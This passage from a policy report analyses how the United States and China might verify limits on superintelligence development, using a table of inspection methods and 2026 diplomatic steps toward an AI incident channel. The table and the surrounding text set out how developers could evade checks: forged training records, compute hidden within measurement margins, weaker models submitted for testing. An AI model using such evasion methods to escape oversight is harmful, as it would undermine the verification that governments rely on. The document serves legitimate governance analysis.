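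The conclusion depends heavily on the low value assigned to racing alone. If that value were 9, a state would need to be at least 50 percent confident in its rival's restraint, and at 11 no inspection could make holding back worthwhile. A leader who trusts the engineers to control the system, and doubts that a rival would start a war over it, might well choose the higher number. Katzke and Futerman describe a government that sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of superintelligence but builds it anyway, because it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build it otherwise. A treaty would also require both governments to believe in the danger, and many influential people in China doubt that today's methods lead to superintelligence.

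A superintelligence project might also be hard to recognise. Katzke and Futerman expect it to need the largest data centres, which outsiders can see, and suggest keeping the computers that train it apart from those that run military AI. But companies already build huge data centres to develop and sell ordinary models, and a more capable commercial model may be a step towards superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman concede that control would be harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed much less computing power.

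### What inspectors could measure

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors must check that a developer uses its declared chips as it says it does, and that it has no large hidden supply of other chips. The table compares the main methods.

| Method | What it measures | What it may reveal | How a developer could evade it | Readiness |
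|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Number, owners and locations of chips | Total computing power and suppliers | Smuggle chips or leave old ones off the list | Simple records are possible now |
| Data-centre inspection | Equipment on site | Layout and weak points | Change the work after inspectors leave | Possible now, but not continuously |
| Checks on training runs | Whether declared work matches what the chips did | Data, code and methods, unless inspectors use secured machines | Forge records or hide work within the margin of error | Needs research and new equipment |
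| Tests on secured machines | A model's score on agreed tests | Level of capability | Submit a weaker model or tamper with the machine | Needs hardware both sides trust |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | What employees know | Potentially any secret they know | Use a few loyal employees | Possible now, with uncertain results |

A registry would track each advanced chip from the factory to its owner. It would help a rival estimate the most computing power a developer could have, much as New START's lists limited what each side had to fear from declared missiles. But the registry would start with large gaps, because smugglers have already taken many of these chips into China.

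Outsiders would therefore also have to search for undeclared data centres. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) treats a facility with about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, as large enough for outsiders to detect. It acknowledges that this number comes from a single study and that deliberate concealment needs more research. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, such a facility would need more than nine months to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law. It would be slow for training a leading model but could still run many experiments. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether heat, sound or images would reveal data centres hidden underwater.

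Inspecting a declared site is the most familiar method. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates it as ready to use but notes that it is labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The most demanding audits, which would combine surprise visits with constant monitoring for deception, are not yet feasible. Inspectors could also note the power lines and cooling equipment that a saboteur would want to attack.

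To check a training run, inspectors could ask the developer to record its data and code and save copies of the model at intervals. They would then repeat randomly chosen parts of the run on a separate, secured computer. If the results match, those parts probably happened as the developer claimed. Inspectors could also use power meters to help check whether the data centre did any undeclared work.

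If inspectors could estimate the work of 100,000 chips only to within 5 percent, the developer could hide the work of 5,000. At the speed assumed above, those chips could perform about 6 × 10^25 operations in a year. Baker and colleagues also list forged data and code as an unsolved problem, because a developer could design them to pass a check that repeats only part of the work.

Inspectors could also intercept the data that chips send one another and look for work that the developer has not declared. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the link between a whole group of computers and the outside world instead, which avoids putting a trusted device on every chip. This monitoring can help check a developer's account of what its computers did, but inspectors would still need another way to decide whether the declared work broke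 the rules.

Tests on secured machines come closest to what the INF sensor did. The developer would load an encrypted model into a computer that neither side could tamper with, which would run agreed tests and output only the scores. A rival could learn how capable the model was without getting the weights. But China and the United States would each worry that a chip designed in the other country had a back door. Inspectors would also need evidence that the developer had submitted its best model. And as the formal models suggest, an accurate score could make a race more dangerous if it showed that two rivals were nearly level.

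Baker and colleagues think states could eventually combine several largely independent verification methods, so that a cheat who defeated one would still have to defeat the others. They found a plausible way to address every difficulty they identified. But they expect developers to be able to get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress, and many of the devices do not exist yet. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need less preparation, though they would probably work less well in a country where employees fear the government.

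These plans cover projects that use thousands of chips for months, so they could miss a small team that finds a much better algorithm. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers how to verify limits on research itself, which would require a much closer look at what scientists are doing. It also warns that studies of verification could guide evaders. Even a complete set of technical tools would not settle the political questions. *How to Catch a GPU* does not work out how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, or what should happen after someone finds a violation.

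### Hotlines, incident notices and shared tests

Governments can take smaller steps that expose much less, such as setting up a hotline. A government whose AI system had got into foreign computers could use it to say quickly that it had not ordered an attack. A developer's government could also ask a rival about a failed training run before treating it as sabotage. The government receiving the explanation might not believe it, but could check it against its own intelligence.

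Incident notices are riskier for the sender, because an honest description of an accident may reveal what an unreleased model can do. Governments are therefore most likely to report incidents that the other side would discover anyway. Safety findings are easier to share when they concern how to test a model or prevent a known failure, because the developer can share them without handing over the model.

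The United States and China began with steps of this kind. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the proposal to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September 2026, and that the talks left out export controls on chips. A Xinhua report in China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), described the exchanges as candid and constructive.

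Presidents Trump and Xi met at the White House that week. Xi said the two countries could continue the dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI, according to the Chinese account in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026). By 26 September they had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). The White House also said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

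Bessent said more about the plans in a speech on 10 November. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as saying that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. If the exchange led American and Chinese testers to measure the same abilities in the same way, each government could interpret the other's published scores more accurately, and both would have tests ready if engineers ever built a machine that both sides trusted.

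The alert channel is still vague. A week after the speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Without an agreed threshold, one government may not report an incident because it considers it too minor, and the other may read that silence as concealment.

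Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The next day Bessent said they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government could easily confirm from outside that the other was doing this, because a weapon looks the same whether an officer weighs each decision or approves whatever the software recommends.

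Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that uncertainty about a rival's politics, for example after a change of leader, can make arms control possible. States that expected deception may then take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive inspections. By contrast, CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists shifting politics in Washington and new American curbs on AI chips among the threats to better relations.

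The dispute over chips also makes verification harder. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that it was still unresolved at the summit. A registry would require China to declare chips smuggled in despite American export controls. An honest list could help Washington find the smugglers and cut off the supply, so Beijing would have a strong reason to omit those chips even if it intended to keep the rest of an agreement.
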